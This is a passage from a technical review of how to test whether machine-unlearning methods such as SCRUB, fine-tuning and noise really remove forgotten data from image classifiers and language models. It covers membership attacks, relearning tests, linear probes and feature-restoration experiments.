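If an attacker who sees only the final network can reliably tell forgotten examples from comparable unseen ones, the forget set has left a trace. That trace can be excessive error as well as leftover knowledge. In the 100-picture test, SCRUB exposed the forgotten pictures mainly by raising the network's error on them too far, whereas fine-tuning exposed them because the network still fit them. Removing the trace would therefore mean lowering the error on those pictures for SCRUB and raising it for fine-tuning.

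A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, because a better attack may succeed. U-LiRA can fail if the outputs do not follow a bell curve. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the forgotten values formed two separate humps, with the same overall average and spread as the unseen values. U-LiRA was about 58% accurate, while a version that fitted the actual shape of the data reached nearly 80%. On a real CIFAR-10 picture they found, fitting the shape raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%. They add that a company could reshape a model's outputs in this way without any retraining, and so pass the test without making the model forget anything more.

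The number of networks also limits what can be measured. With 512 in each group, the competition's method could not measure an ε above about 6.2 unless a rule separated the groups perfectly. Rare but serious leaks can go unnoticed in a sample of that size.

All these attacks also rely on the network's outputs, usually just the probability it gives the correct label, so even the strongest can score 50%, no better than chance, on a network that has only suppressed the forget set.

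## Relearning tests: does the forgotten data come back with further training?

Siddiqui and colleagues ran a simple membership attack on a network treated with SCRUB. The attack was right 51.6% of the time, close to the 52.2% for a retrained network. But after some further training on other pictures, the SCRUB network again labelled nearly all the forgotten pictures correctly.

A relearning test measures this kind of recovery. The tester trains both the treated network and a retrained network further, then compares how fast and how far each improves on the forget set. If the forget set has left nothing in the treated network's weights, that network should improve no faster or further than the retrained one.

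A small example shows how a model can have a head start in relearning forgotten data. Suppose the model's output is the product of a feature weight f and an output weight s, and the forgotten example has a target of 2. Original training reached f = 2 and s = 1. A method that only suppresses the example sets s to 0 and leaves f at 2. Retraining without the example leaves both weights at their small starting values, say 0.1. The two resulting models give almost the same output, 0 and 0.01.

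Suppose we then train both models on the forgotten example, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1. The suppressed model's output passes 1.9 after 5 steps, while the retrained model's takes 21. The gradient for s is proportional to f, so a large leftover f makes s recover quickly.

### Relearn time

In their first scrubbing experiments, Golatkar and colleagues trained each network on the forget set again and counted the passes until the loss fell to a fixed threshold. Gradient ascent and random relabelling had come close to the retrained model's error when the forget set was a whole class, but networks treated with these methods relearned the forgotten pictures very quickly. Networks treated with Fisher or variational scrubbing took longer, closer to the retrained model's time.

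After plain fine-tuning, the network also relearned the forget set quickly, but this adds little to what the prediction tests showed. On CIFAR-10, its error on that set was at most 10%, so it had hardly anything to relearn.

The result for scrubbing is harder to interpret because the noise had also damaged the networks' performance on retained pictures, and a damaged network may learn anything more slowly. The goal should therefore be to match the retrained model's relearn time, rather than to make relearning take as long as possible.

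Relearn time also depends on the chosen threshold and ignores what happens before the network reaches it. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose adding up the excess loss at every step instead:

delay = Σ (loss on the forget set after t steps − lowest achievable loss), for t from 0 to K

Suppose the lowest achievable loss is 0. A network whose loss goes 2, 1, 0.5, 0 has a delay of 3.5, and one whose loss goes 2, 1.9, 1.5, 0 has a delay of 5.4. Both reach 0 at the same step, but the first recovers most of its performance earlier.

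For a convex loss and gradient descent, they prove that the delay is at most the starting excess loss multiplied by the condition number, which is the largest curvature of the loss divided by the smallest. A high condition number makes gradient descent slow. Their method is designed to raise both the starting excess loss and the condition number. At each step it raises the loss on the forget set, shrinks the weights slightly and adds random noise, while training on the retain set.

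In tests on TinyImageNet with a ResNet-50, fine-tuning and SCRUB had shorter relearning delays than the versions with noise. The ranking stayed much the same for learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.0001. When the forget set was a random 30% of the data, the predictions of the version with noise and no gradient ascent were also closer to those of a retrained network. It labelled 51% of the forgotten pictures correctly, compared with 47% for the retrained network, 61% for fine-tuning and 64% for SCRUB.

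Tran and Woo treat a longer delay in relearning as better, rather than using the retrained model's delay as the target. SalUn also had a long delay, but it had reduced accuracy on the retained pictures to 57%, compared with 93% for retraining. A method designed to raise the condition number could also slow relearning by making the loss harder to minimise, without removing any information.

In an image generator trained to stop producing unwanted content, the noise made relearning slightly faster instead of slower. For one base method, the delay fell from 538 to 524. Tran and Woo suggest this happened because they had to retrain the generator with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, instead of ordinary gradient descent.

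### Recovery without the forgotten pictures

Training on the forget set itself teaches even a retrained model the missing labels, so the test has to rely on differences in speed. Siddiqui and colleagues avoided this by training on the retain set alone. Their experiment went as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 300 passes.
2. Choose 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, a tenth of that class, as the forget set.
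3. Apply a forgetting method for up to 100 passes, with settings chosen to balance forget accuracy against test accuracy.
4. Train the result for 10 more passes on the retain set only, at a learning rate of 0.00001.
5. Do the same to a network retrained without the 500 pictures.

The extra training raised the SCRUB network's accuracy on the forget set from around 50% to nearly 100%, while the retrained network's accuracy stayed just below 50%. Random relabelling and Circuit Breakers failed in the same way. Circuit Breakers pushes the network's internal activations for forgotten examples away from their original values.

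Too little computation is unlikely to explain these failures, because each forgetting run took about 2.5 hours, almost as long as the 3 hours of original training.

The team also repeated the test with some of the forgotten pictures added to the retain set, and measured accuracy on the rest, which were left out of this training. With 10 or 100 aeroplanes added, the retrained network improved slightly. When the forget set contained 500 unusual pictures from all ten classes, the retrained network did not improve, but many of the treated networks still returned to nearly 100% accuracy.

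Each experiment was a single run, so the results have no error bars. The gap between 50% and 100% is too large to be chance variation between a few hundred pictures, but small differences between methods could be due to chance. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and, more weakly, on Imagenette, a collection of larger photographs. On Imagenette, further training raised forget accuracy from 86% to 93% in the network treated with SCRUB, while accuracy in the retrained network fell from 68% to 64%.

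### Why the test needs unusual pictures

Siddiqui and colleagues used an existing score to choose the pictures, based on how well each one fits the patterns in the rest of the data. The retrained network labelled essentially all typical aeroplanes correctly before any relearning, so a recovery on those pictures in a treated network would not have shown that their influence remained.

Randomly chosen aeroplane pictures gave almost the same result as typical ones, because most pictures in a class are typical. Many tests of forgetting use random forget sets, so they could easily miss the recovery seen with unusual pictures. The experiment is less informative about how much a network remembers of a typical picture, because accuracy on those pictures is too high to reveal any trace that might remain.

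Unusual pictures also have little in common, so learning to recognise one barely helps with the next. This explains why adding 100 of them did not help the retrained network when they came from all classes.

### How retained pictures could restore forgotten ones

The recovery resembles the drop in forget error that Kurmanji and colleagues saw during SCRUB's repair passes. Training on the retain set alone is much like running more repair passes, and it no longer pushes the outputs on forgotten pictures away from the original model's outputs.

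Suppose the original network gives a forgotten example the output 3 and a retained one the output 1. A forgetting method adds a new weight i, which lowers the forgotten example's output by i and the retained example's by 0.1 × i. With i = 2, the forgotten example's output drops to 1, the same as the retrained model's, and the retained example's drops only to 0.8.

Further training on the retained example then removes i, because i is the only source of error on that example. With squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, i shrinks by 0.2% per step. After 1,150 steps, about as many as in three passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, i has shrunk by 90% and the output on the forgotten example is back to 2.8. A retrained model has no such weight to remove, so its output on the forgotten example stays at 1.

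Siddiqui and colleagues also tested whether the extra training had to use pictures the network had already trained on. They gave a SCRUB network the extra training with unseen test pictures in place of the retain set. Forget accuracy recovered somewhat less, especially when they added few or no forgotten pictures. The retain set may work better because the original weights fitted it and the forgotten pictures together, so fitting it closely again moves the network back towards those weights. But the test set is only a fifth the size of the retain set. If the number of passes was the same, the network was trained for far fewer steps, which could explain part of the difference.

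*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) proposes a test for class forgetting that needs only the treated network and the identity of the forgotten class, with no real pictures. The test creates artificial inputs for the network's final classifier. Inputs that the classifier confidently assigns to a retained class stand in for the retain set, and inputs it is unsure about stand in for the forgotten class. The reasoning is that the forgotten class's region among the network's features may survive even if the classifier no longer labels the class correctly. The class counts as recoverable if training on these inputs raises accuracy on that class by a set amount without lowering retained accuracy by more than another set amount.

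Such a test would help an outside auditor who has no access to the training data. It still needs a comparison with a retrained network, because that network may also give an unfamiliar class its own region.

### Distance and barriers between networks

To investigate why some methods resisted relearning better than others, Siddiqui and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between the original and treated weights (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). SCRUB, random relabelling and Circuit Breakers, which all failed the test badly, had moved the weights only a short way. Methods that moved the weights further generally resisted relearning better.

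They also checked for a barrier between the two networks, using a technique called linear mode connectivity. For a mixing number m between 0 and 1, they built a network with the weights

(1 − m) × original weights + m × treated weights

and measured its accuracy. If accuracy stays high for every m, the two networks are connected. If it collapses somewhere in between, a barrier of high loss separates them. The original and retrained networks had a barrier between them, even though both had started from the same random weights. The original and SCRUB networks had none. SCRUB had apparently stayed in the same low-loss region as the original, where further training could easily lead back.

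How far the weights moved predicted resistance to relearning better than the loss barrier between the two networks did. CBFT, one of the team's own methods, deliberately raises the loss halfway between the networks. It produced a large barrier but moved the weights only a short distance, and on CIFAR-10 it resisted relearning less well than methods that moved them further. On CIFAR-100, however, it did resist relearning.

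### Weight decay, noise and their cost

In these experiments, fine-tuning without a penalty on the weights did not make the network forget the unusual aeroplanes at all, as the linear theory would suggest. Fine-tuning with weight decay or with the L1 penalty of Jia and colleagues did, but slowly, and the resulting networks were more resistant to relearning than those produced by SCRUB.

Adding noise first worked much faster. Siddiqui and colleagues' method, Weight Distortion, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. Certified noisy fine-tuning also combines noise with fine-tuning, but Weight Distortion doesn't use clipping and has no proof of unlearning.

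The table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10. "After" means after the further training on retained pictures.

| Method | Passes | Forget accuracy before | Forget accuracy after | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 | 100% | 100% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Weight decay | 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Weight decay | 30 | 77.8% | 93.6% | 91.7% | 93.2% |
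| Weight decay | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 88.2% | 92.8% |
| Noise | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 84.5% | 90.1% |
| Noise | 10 | 52.8% | 61.4% | 86.3% | 89.9% |
| Noise | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 86.0% | 89.6% |

A single pass after adding noise gave more protection than 100 passes with weight decay, but neither method matched the retrained network, which stayed below 50%. Some of the rise after noise may be the network recovering in general, since test accuracy also rose, but the final figure is still about ten points too high. The noise seems to have removed most, but not all, of the influence of the forgotten pictures.

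The original test accuracy was probably about 94%, since one pass with weight decay had barely changed the network. Adding noise lowered it by eight or nine points. Further training on the retain set recovered about half of that drop, but also restored some of the network's performance on the forgotten data. The methods that best resisted relearning had the lowest test accuracy.

The size of the noise helps explain both results. In the largest layers of a ResNet-18, standard random initialization gives the weights a standard deviation of about 0.02. Noise of the same size therefore nearly reinitializes parts of the network, which then has to relearn much of the retain set during fine-tuning.

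The success of weight decay is more surprising, because ordinary decay should hardly change the weights at such a low learning rate. The reason is probably Adam, which the team used for the original training. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent size, so even very weak decay can move a weight by about the learning rate at every step. If the team also used Adam for forgetting, decay could move a weight by at most 0.004 in one pass and 0.4 in 100 passes where the loss gradient doesn't oppose it. A 0.4 change is enough to bring most weights to zero, and the gradual movement fits the slow improvement in the table.

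### Does distance cause erasure?

Moving a network's weights a long way does not by itself erase anything. In many networks, one can double the weights leading into a hidden unit and halve the weights leading out of it without changing any output. This moves the weights far from their original values, but the network still contains everything it did before.

The direction in which the weights move also matters. In the earlier two-weight example, moving the original weights (1, 2) a distance of 2 to the retrained weights (1, 0) removes all influence of the forgotten point. Moving them the same distance to (1, 4) makes the model predict 5 for that point, which is further from the retrained model's prediction of 1 than the original model's prediction was.

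In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) added random noise to a language model with 14 billion weights. This moved the weights a distance of about 404, almost as far as a forgetting method that moved them 443. But the noise only reduced accuracy on the questions to be forgotten from 58.3% to 56.2%, whereas the forgetting method reduced it to 42.9%. The noise on each weight had a standard deviation of only 0.004, but the total distance was large because the model has so many weights. Distances from networks of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

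They propose a score that is high when the changes fall on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. They tested how well this score and distance each ranked 24 treated language models by how much forgotten text came back. On a scale where −1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation, the score reached −0.74 and distance only −0.10. The 24 models did not include any treated with their own forgetting method, which they had designed around the same idea as the score. The score is better at separating targeted changes from diffuse ones than at ranking methods that change every weight a little.

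Their explanation is the same as in the two-weight example. Training on retained data cannot change a weight whose input is inactive on those data, so it cannot restore such a weight once the forgetting method has removed it. The protection is weaker against an attacker who has some of the forgotten examples, because the attacker can use them to reactivate that input.

Siddiqui and colleagues also changed distance directly, and their results give some evidence on the other side. One of their methods trains the network to move away from its original weights while still fitting the retain set, and it was among the most resistant on CIFAR-10. But fitting the retain set steers the movement towards weights that the retained pictures do not need, including any that served only the forgotten ones. The most plausible reading is that moving away helps when it changes those weights, and that distance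 is otherwise a by-product.

### Language models

Forgotten text can also return in language models after training on other text. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) made a model forget material about Harry Potter, then trained it on passages that never mentioned Hermione Granger. The model began to give her name again, in more than 70% of answers after light unlearning and less often after more extensive unlearning. The correct reference point is less clear here than for pictures, because a large language model is hard to retrain without one subject, the same fact may appear in many documents, and a model can sometimes infer it from related text. Tests with invented facts avoid much of this problem. Chen and colleagues used fictional authors and a reference model never trained on the facts to be forgotten. On a measure of how easily the text can be extracted, further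 training on retained facts left the reference model at 0.06 but raised a small model treated with gradient ascent from 0.09 to 0.28.

Whether forgotten data comes back may depend more on the wording of the further training data than on its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* made a model forget the full names of fictional authors. Training on identically worded questions about different authors restored the names more effectively than training on other facts about the same authors, even though those facts included the names. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than the other methods, but training on the similarly worded questions restored them completely. The likely reason is that forgetting had mostly suppressed the standard phrasing of the answers and affected the names less. When the forget set contained the same questions in varied wording, 50 steps of gradient ascent were enough to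 prevent the names from returning.

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suggest that forgetting often installs an inhibitor, a shared mechanism that blocks a whole set of answers and that further training can remove. In a small classifier that had forgotten two groups of points, A and B, relearning B raised accuracy on A from 2% to 93%. They next made the classifier forget A while keeping B, then forget both, so that A would have its own inhibitor. Relearning B then raised accuracy on A to only 30%, but relearning A still raised accuracy on B to 96%, so the protection worked in only one direction. The experiment supports the idea of a shared inhibitor but does not identify one inside a large model.

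## Tests of internal representations: what remains beneath the outputs?

Relearning tests change a network's weights to see whether forgotten data come back. Researchers can also leave the weights unchanged and examine what the network computes before it produces an output.

In an image classifier, all the layers except the last turn a picture into a list of numbers called features. The last layer, called the final classifier, computes each label's score as a weighted sum of those features. A network may stop outputting the label "bird" because its features no longer distinguish birds from other things, or because the final classifier no longer uses features that still distinguish them.

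A linear probe tests whether a network's features still distinguish the classes it was meant to forget. The tester freezes the network, replaces its final classifier with a new one, and trains the new classifier on the same features, using the correct labels for both retained and forgotten classes. If birds are a forgotten class and the new classifier recognises them in test pictures, the features still distinguish birds.

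The hiding trick, which removes one label's score, is the extreme case. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that it leaves the result of every probe unchanged. It also can't turn a correct answer on a retained picture into a wrong one, because the removed score was not the highest.

The probe has to train on the forgotten labels. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) tested a method that had left accuracy on the forgotten classes at 100%. When they trained a new final classifier on only the retained classes, that accuracy fell to 0%, simply because the new classifier had not been trained on the forgotten labels. But when a probe is trained on those labels, its accuracy reflects both what the network kept and what the probe has just learned. Only a comparison with a retrained model can separate the two.

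### Probing fine-tuned and SCRUB networks

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, probed ResNets after class forgetting. They trained the original and retrained networks from random weights, so no earlier training could have taught the retrained networks the forgotten class. They also used a simpler test that averages the features of each class and assigns each test picture to the class with the nearest average. They removed one CIFAR-10 class at a time, and the table shows accuracy on test pictures of the forgotten class, averaged over all ten choices.

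| Network | Output | Linear probe | Nearest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Retrained model | 0.0% | 77.4% | 47.1% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 47.7% | 89.7% | 89.6% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 74.8% | 55.3% |
| Random relabelling | 0.0% | 92.5% | 80.3% |

A probe for the class scored 74.8% on SCRUB's model and 77.4% on the retrained model, which had never trained on that class, so this result is no evidence that SCRUB kept anything. The nearest-average test gives some evidence that SCRUB kept information about the class, but SCRUB's score on it had a standard deviation of 11 points across the ten classes.

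Fine-tuning had already failed the output test, because the fine-tuned model still sometimes gave the missing label, which a retrained model never does. Probing showed that the features had hardly changed. Output accuracy on the class had halved, but the probe's accuracy fell by only four points and stayed 12 points above its accuracy on the retrained model, so most of the apparent forgetting was suppression of the label in the outputs.

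Gao and colleagues also removed classes from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, sometimes several at once. The next table gives the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes.

| Classes removed | Original | Fine-tuning | SCRUB | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 74.8% | 77.4% |
| 3 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 94.0% | 90.4% | 78.2% | 67.3% |
| 1 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 75.0% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 85.2% |
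| 10 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 75.9% | 74.5% | 66.9% | 60.9% |
| 1 of 200 (TinyImageNet) | 60.8% | 56.0% | 56.0% | 46.4% |
| 20 of 200 (TinyImageNet) | 66.1% | 63.8% | 56.9% | 30.4% |

When several classes were removed, they were easier to identify from SCRUB's features than from the retrained model's, by 6 to 27 points. This is evidence that SCRUB left a real trace of them. The trace probably shows up here because the retain set contained less that was useful for recognizing the removed classes. The ten CIFAR-100 classes, for example, made up two complete groups of related classes, so the retrained network had no closely related classes to learn from. Fine-tuning did worse than SCRUB in all three tests, and the removed classes were almost as easy to identify from its features as from the original model's.

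For a single CIFAR-100 class, probe accuracy was higher for the retrained model than for the original, even though the retrained model had never been trained on that class's pictures. A likely reason is that the original network had fitted its training pictures so closely that their features were bunched more tightly than those of test pictures, making them misleading training data for the probe. The retrained network had not been trained on either set, so it would not have this mismatch. Whatever the cause, a probe cannot detect leftover information in this setting.

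In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) define the forgetting gap as a treated network's probe accuracy minus the retrained model's. They studied networks split between organisations that send each other features, so the features are exposed to outsiders in normal use. Their probe only had to detect whether a picture belonged to the forgotten class. After fine-tuning, the gap was 7.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.0 points on a set of chest X-rays that included COVID-19 cases. They didn't test SCRUB, and they left Fisher scrubbing out of the probing because it had reduced accuracy on the retained classes to below 14% on every picture dataset. How much a probe could read from a scrubbed network that still works remains unknown.

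Another of their baselines, Boundary Unlearning, was a clear case of suppression. On the X-rays, its output accuracy on the forgotten class was 0%, but the probe scored 94.7%, 15.4 points above the retrained model. A low probe score can also be misleading. On CIFAR-10, the probe score for UNSIR, another method, was 13.3 points below the retrained model's, but UNSIR's features had become less informative in general, and its accuracy on the retained classes had fallen to 23%.

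### Why a retrained network can recognise a class it never saw

A network that has learned to detect fur, wings and wheels can use those features to represent a new kind of animal or vehicle. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (Cai, Kim and Joo, 2026) measured this in models retrained without certain classes, across 66 combinations of dataset, network and number of classes removed. Probes recognised the missing classes, and did better when the original model was more accurate. On CIFAR-100, the probe scored 75.5% on a retrained ResNet-18 and 4.6% on one with random weights, so the ability comes from training on the other classes, not from the probe alone.

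Cai and colleagues conclude that removing a class's data and making the class unrecognisable are different goals. They give the example of a face recognition service that deletes a person's data but still releases features computed from photographs. Anyone with pictures of that person can train a classifier on those features to recognise them, even if the service has retrained its network from scratch.

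Their method, ERASE, addresses the second goal. It keeps the original weights and edits the features before releasing them, so that a forgotten class's features look like those of the remaining classes. New classifiers then rarely recognise the forgotten classes. This could protect the person in the example from recognition, but it erases nothing from the weights, and anyone who obtained the network could skip the editing.

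### Features and classifier out of line

Gao and colleagues explain the difference between output and probe results with a pattern called neural collapse. Late in training, the features of all pictures in a class gather around their average, and the final classifier's weights for that class point in the same direction as the average.

Suppose a network has two features, and their averages for cats, dogs and birds are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are equally spaced around a circle. If the classifier's weights equal these averages, a typical bird scores 1 for "bird" and −0.5 for each of the other labels. If the signs of the "bird" weights are then reversed, giving (0.5, 0.87), the bird's score for its own label drops to −1, below its scores for the other two. A typical cat or dog still scores 1 for its own label and 0.5 for "bird". The network now mislabels typical birds but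 still labels typical cats and dogs correctly, and its features have not changed. A probe can still identify the birds by relearning the old weights.

Gao and colleagues prove that something close to this reversal is the best solution for a method that raises the loss on the forgotten class, lowers it on the others, and penalizes large weights. The proof assumes that the features have collapsed and that their averages stay fixed during forgetting. In their CIFAR-10 networks, the forgotten class's weights moved out of alignment with its average feature, while the retained classes' weights stayed mostly aligned with theirs.

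The explanation fits random relabelling best. Output accuracy on the forgotten class fell to nearly zero within the first few steps, while the probe's accuracy barely changed throughout the run. The explanation fits SCRUB less well, because SCRUB lowered the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94% to 75%, so it must have changed the features too.

To test how little of a network must change for its outputs to show forgetting, Gao and colleagues applied the same methods to the final classifier alone. Accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class fell to 0% with both fine-tuning and SCRUB, and accuracy on the retained classes stayed at about 93%. Both networks would pass an output test for class forgetting, even though their features were still those of the original model.

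Their remedy keeps the classifier from drifting away from the features. Before each pass, it sets every label's weights to the current average features of that class and then holds them fixed, so the forgetting method has to change the features instead. With the remedy, the probe's accuracy after SCRUB fell from 74.8% to 60.7% on CIFAR-10, but the output accuracy on the forgotten class rose from 0% to 33.8%. Gao and colleagues count a probe score below the retrained model's as a success, but if the aim is to match retraining, both the 60.7% and the 33.8% miss it. They also say the improved methods consistently score below the retrained model, but with 20 TinyImageNet classes removed, SCRUB with the remedy scored 54.3%, against 30.4% for retraining.

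### Writing the old features back in

The restoration test of Jang and colleagues inserts the original model's features into the treated model, whereas a probe reads features out of a network. They used a 12-layer image transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or Imagenette. The forgotten classes were birds and petrol pumps.

Single activations in a network often respond to several unrelated things. The team therefore trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then chose the features that best identified the forgotten class:

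1. Record which features are active on the patches of each picture, and discard those that are always or never active.
2. For each feature, compute the precision P (how often the class is present when the feature is active) and the recall R (how often the feature is active when the class is present).
3. Combine them into an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), and keep the features with the highest scores, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 40 for Imagenette.

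A feature that was active on every picture in a ten-class dataset would have 100% recall but 10% precision, for an F1 score of 0.18. The selection worked well in the original model, where removing the 20 bird features lowered accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 points and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than a quarter of a point.

To restore a feature, the test replaces its value in the treated network with

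treated value + 10 × (original value − treated value)

It then converts the result back into ordinary activations and runs the remaining layers. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class before restoration and after restoring the features at layer 8, 9 or 10.

| Network | Birds, before | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Pumps, before | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
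| Retrained from the pretrained model | 0.0% | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 84.8% | 99.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 46.9% | 45.9% | 51.3% | 94.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 84.7% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 95.9% |
| EU-k | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods, including SCRUB and fine-tuning, only suppress the class. But the retrained reference network did about as badly as SCRUB on birds and worse on petrol pumps at layers 8 and 9. The test therefore gives almost no sign that SCRUB left more behind than retraining did.

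The reference network is open to question because its pretraining probably included many pictures of birds. It is a fair reference for removing the influence of the CIFAR-10 bird pictures, but it cannot show how a network never trained on birds would behave. Testing that would require a network trained from random weights without bird pictures.

A more serious problem is that the restored information comes from the original model. For each picture, the test takes that model's bird features and amplifies them. If a feature has a value of 3 in the original and 1 in the treated network, the formula gives 1 + 10 × (3 − 1), or 21, which is seven times the original value. A treated network whose early layers could no longer detect birds might still answer "bird" when it receives such a strong signal from outside. The test mainly measures how the later layers respond to the original model's features,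 and provides little evidence about whether the treated network can still produce them.

The retrained network's results support this reading. Pretraining may have given it features for birds, but its final classifier learned the ten CIFAR-10 labels afterwards, with no picture labelled "bird". Inherited features alone therefore don't explain why it gives that label. Perhaps an amplified signal unlike any retained class lowers the other nine scores until "bird" has the highest. Copying the features without amplification, or inserting equally strong random ones, would help to test this explanation.

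EU-k, which retrains only the last layers from random weights, is the paper's example of real deletion. But a score of 0% does not show that EU-k deleted the class from the whole network. The layers it freezes are identical to the original model's, so when the test restores one of them, the difference in the formula is zero and the test cannot recover anything.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders can find features even in networks with random weights, and that the results depend on how many features may be active at once.

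### Erasing at several layers

Yong and colleagues compared networks with retrained ones using a similarity score called centred kernel alignment. This score compares two tables, one for each network, that list how similar the network's features are for every pair of pictures. A score of 1 means the features are arranged the same way in both networks.

On the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, the SCRUB model's features had an average similarity of 0.52 to those of the ten retrained networks, compared with 0.80 for another retrained network and 0.58 for the original model before forgetting. SCRUB reduced accuracy on the class to 0%, but it also made the features slightly less like a retrained network's. This is good evidence that SCRUB doesn't reproduce retraining internally, but weaker evidence that information remains, because disturbing the features can lower the similarity even when it destroys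 information.

*Erase at the Core* measures what remains more directly, with an index that estimates how much information the features in the network's last blocks carry about the forgotten labels. The retrained model scores 0 and the original model scores 1. After SCRUB removed 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K, a large photograph collection, the index was 0.70, while accuracy on the forgotten classes' test pictures was 1.1%. After it removed 10 CIFAR-100 classes, the index was 0.58 and accuracy was 0%. These results agree with the multi-class probes of Gao and colleagues, and ordinary transfer from the retained classes cannot explain them because the scale starts at the retrained model.

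The paper's own method tries to erase a class at several depths. It attaches a small network after each of the first three stages of a ResNet-50 and uses the original final classifier at the fourth. At every stage, training pulls the features of forgotten images towards those of retained images, while a classifier keeps the retained classes recognisable. The method gives deeper stages more weight because they hold more class-specific features. The index fell to 0.05 on ImageNet-1K and 0.29 on CIFAR-100.

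On ImageNet-1K, the method was 73.8% accurate on test images of the retained classes, compared with 77.6% for retraining and 65.7% for SCRUB. It also changed the network's features on the forgotten classes far more than retraining did. Their similarity to the original model's features, measured by the alignment score, was 0.39, compared with 0.86 for the retrained model. The paper treats a lower similarity as better, but a method that aims to match retraining should score near 0.86. Adding the multi-layer training to two existing methods helped little, lowering their indexes from 0.54 to 0.51 and from 0.87 to 0.85. The paper offers no formal guarantee of erasure.

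### Features that forgetting should add

Dolgova and colleagues prove that forgetting can require a network to learn something new. Tests for leftover traces are based on the assumption that forgetting only removes what the network has learned.

In their example, every data point has a shortcut, a number that always identifies the label. It also has a pair of numbers whose product has the same sign as the label in the retain set and the opposite sign in the forget set. Suppose the forget set is 10% of the data, and the product has a size of 0.1 in the retain set and 0.9 in the forget set. Across all the data, the product's positive and negative correlations with the label cancel exactly (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0), so the original network learns only the shortcut. Without the forget set, the product becomes useful for predicting the label, and in a network retrained for long enough it far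 outweighs the shortcut. This can happen however small the forget set is.

Erasing the original network's features would never produce the missing one. Random relabelling combined with fine-tuning doesn't produce it either, at least not in the right proportion. With a 10% forget set, the shortcut ends up 4.5 times as strong as the product feature by the paper's measure, whereas under retraining this ratio goes to zero. Gradient ascent eventually gets the balance right but can take almost as long as retraining. The theorems do not cover fine-tuning alone, but the coloured-digit experiment of Block and colleagues found that networks similarly tended not to switch features.

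Dolgova and colleagues then tested eight methods, including fine-tuning but not SCRUB or scrubbing, for removing 20 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes from a small pretrained transformer. Fine-tuning reduced accuracy on those classes to 0.3%, a success by the usual test. The team then froze the features and trained a new classifier on them to identify 102 kinds of flower. The classifier was 79.6% accurate with the fine-tuned model's features, compared with 90.3% with the retrained model's and 89.7% with the original's.

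Gao and colleagues found a different failure, in which gentle fine-tuning left the features almost unchanged. Here the fine-tuning was strong enough to remove the classes from the outputs, but accuracy on the whole test set was nearly six points below the retrained model's. The features had moved away from the original model's but did not match the retrained model's. SalUn had a similar problem. Adding the missing features from a retrained network recovered most of its lost accuracy on flowers, while adding random features did not, so the missing features seem to have caused the loss.

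### Why probes do not suit individual examples

Probes are well suited to testing whether a network has forgotten a class, because the features of a class usually form a cluster that a linear classifier can separate from the rest. Randomly selected pictures don't form such a cluster. When Yu and colleagues removed a random 5% or 10% of the pictures in each dataset and trained a probe to tell forgotten pictures from retained ones, the probe's accuracy stayed around 50% for every method, including retraining.

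A probe score of 50% doesn't show that a method worked, because a method that did nothing would score about the same. The network would have trained on both groups and would represent them alike. After retraining, the network has seen only the retained pictures, but the probe still found no difference between the groups. One reason may be that training on a picture changes its features differently in each class. Cat pictures used in training may have stronger cat features and dog pictures stronger dog features, and no single weighted sum of features captures both.

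Training a probe to predict the pictures' ordinary labels doesn't help much either. If most cats stay in the retain set, a retrained network will have good cat features, and the probe will classify most of the forgotten cats correctly whether or not their influence remains. Attacks that test each picture separately and relearning tests with unusual pictures work better here.

Comparing whole sets of features can still work when the forgotten examples have something in common. Dolgova and colleagues removed 4.64% of the CIFAR-100 training images, all of them sea animals with blue borders or plants with green ones, and kept other images of the same classes. The retrained networks again had different features from the original ones, and the forgetting methods did not reliably reproduce the retrained networks' features. The comparison used 20 networks of each kind, which is practical for small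 classifiers but not for a company trying to avoid even one retraining run.
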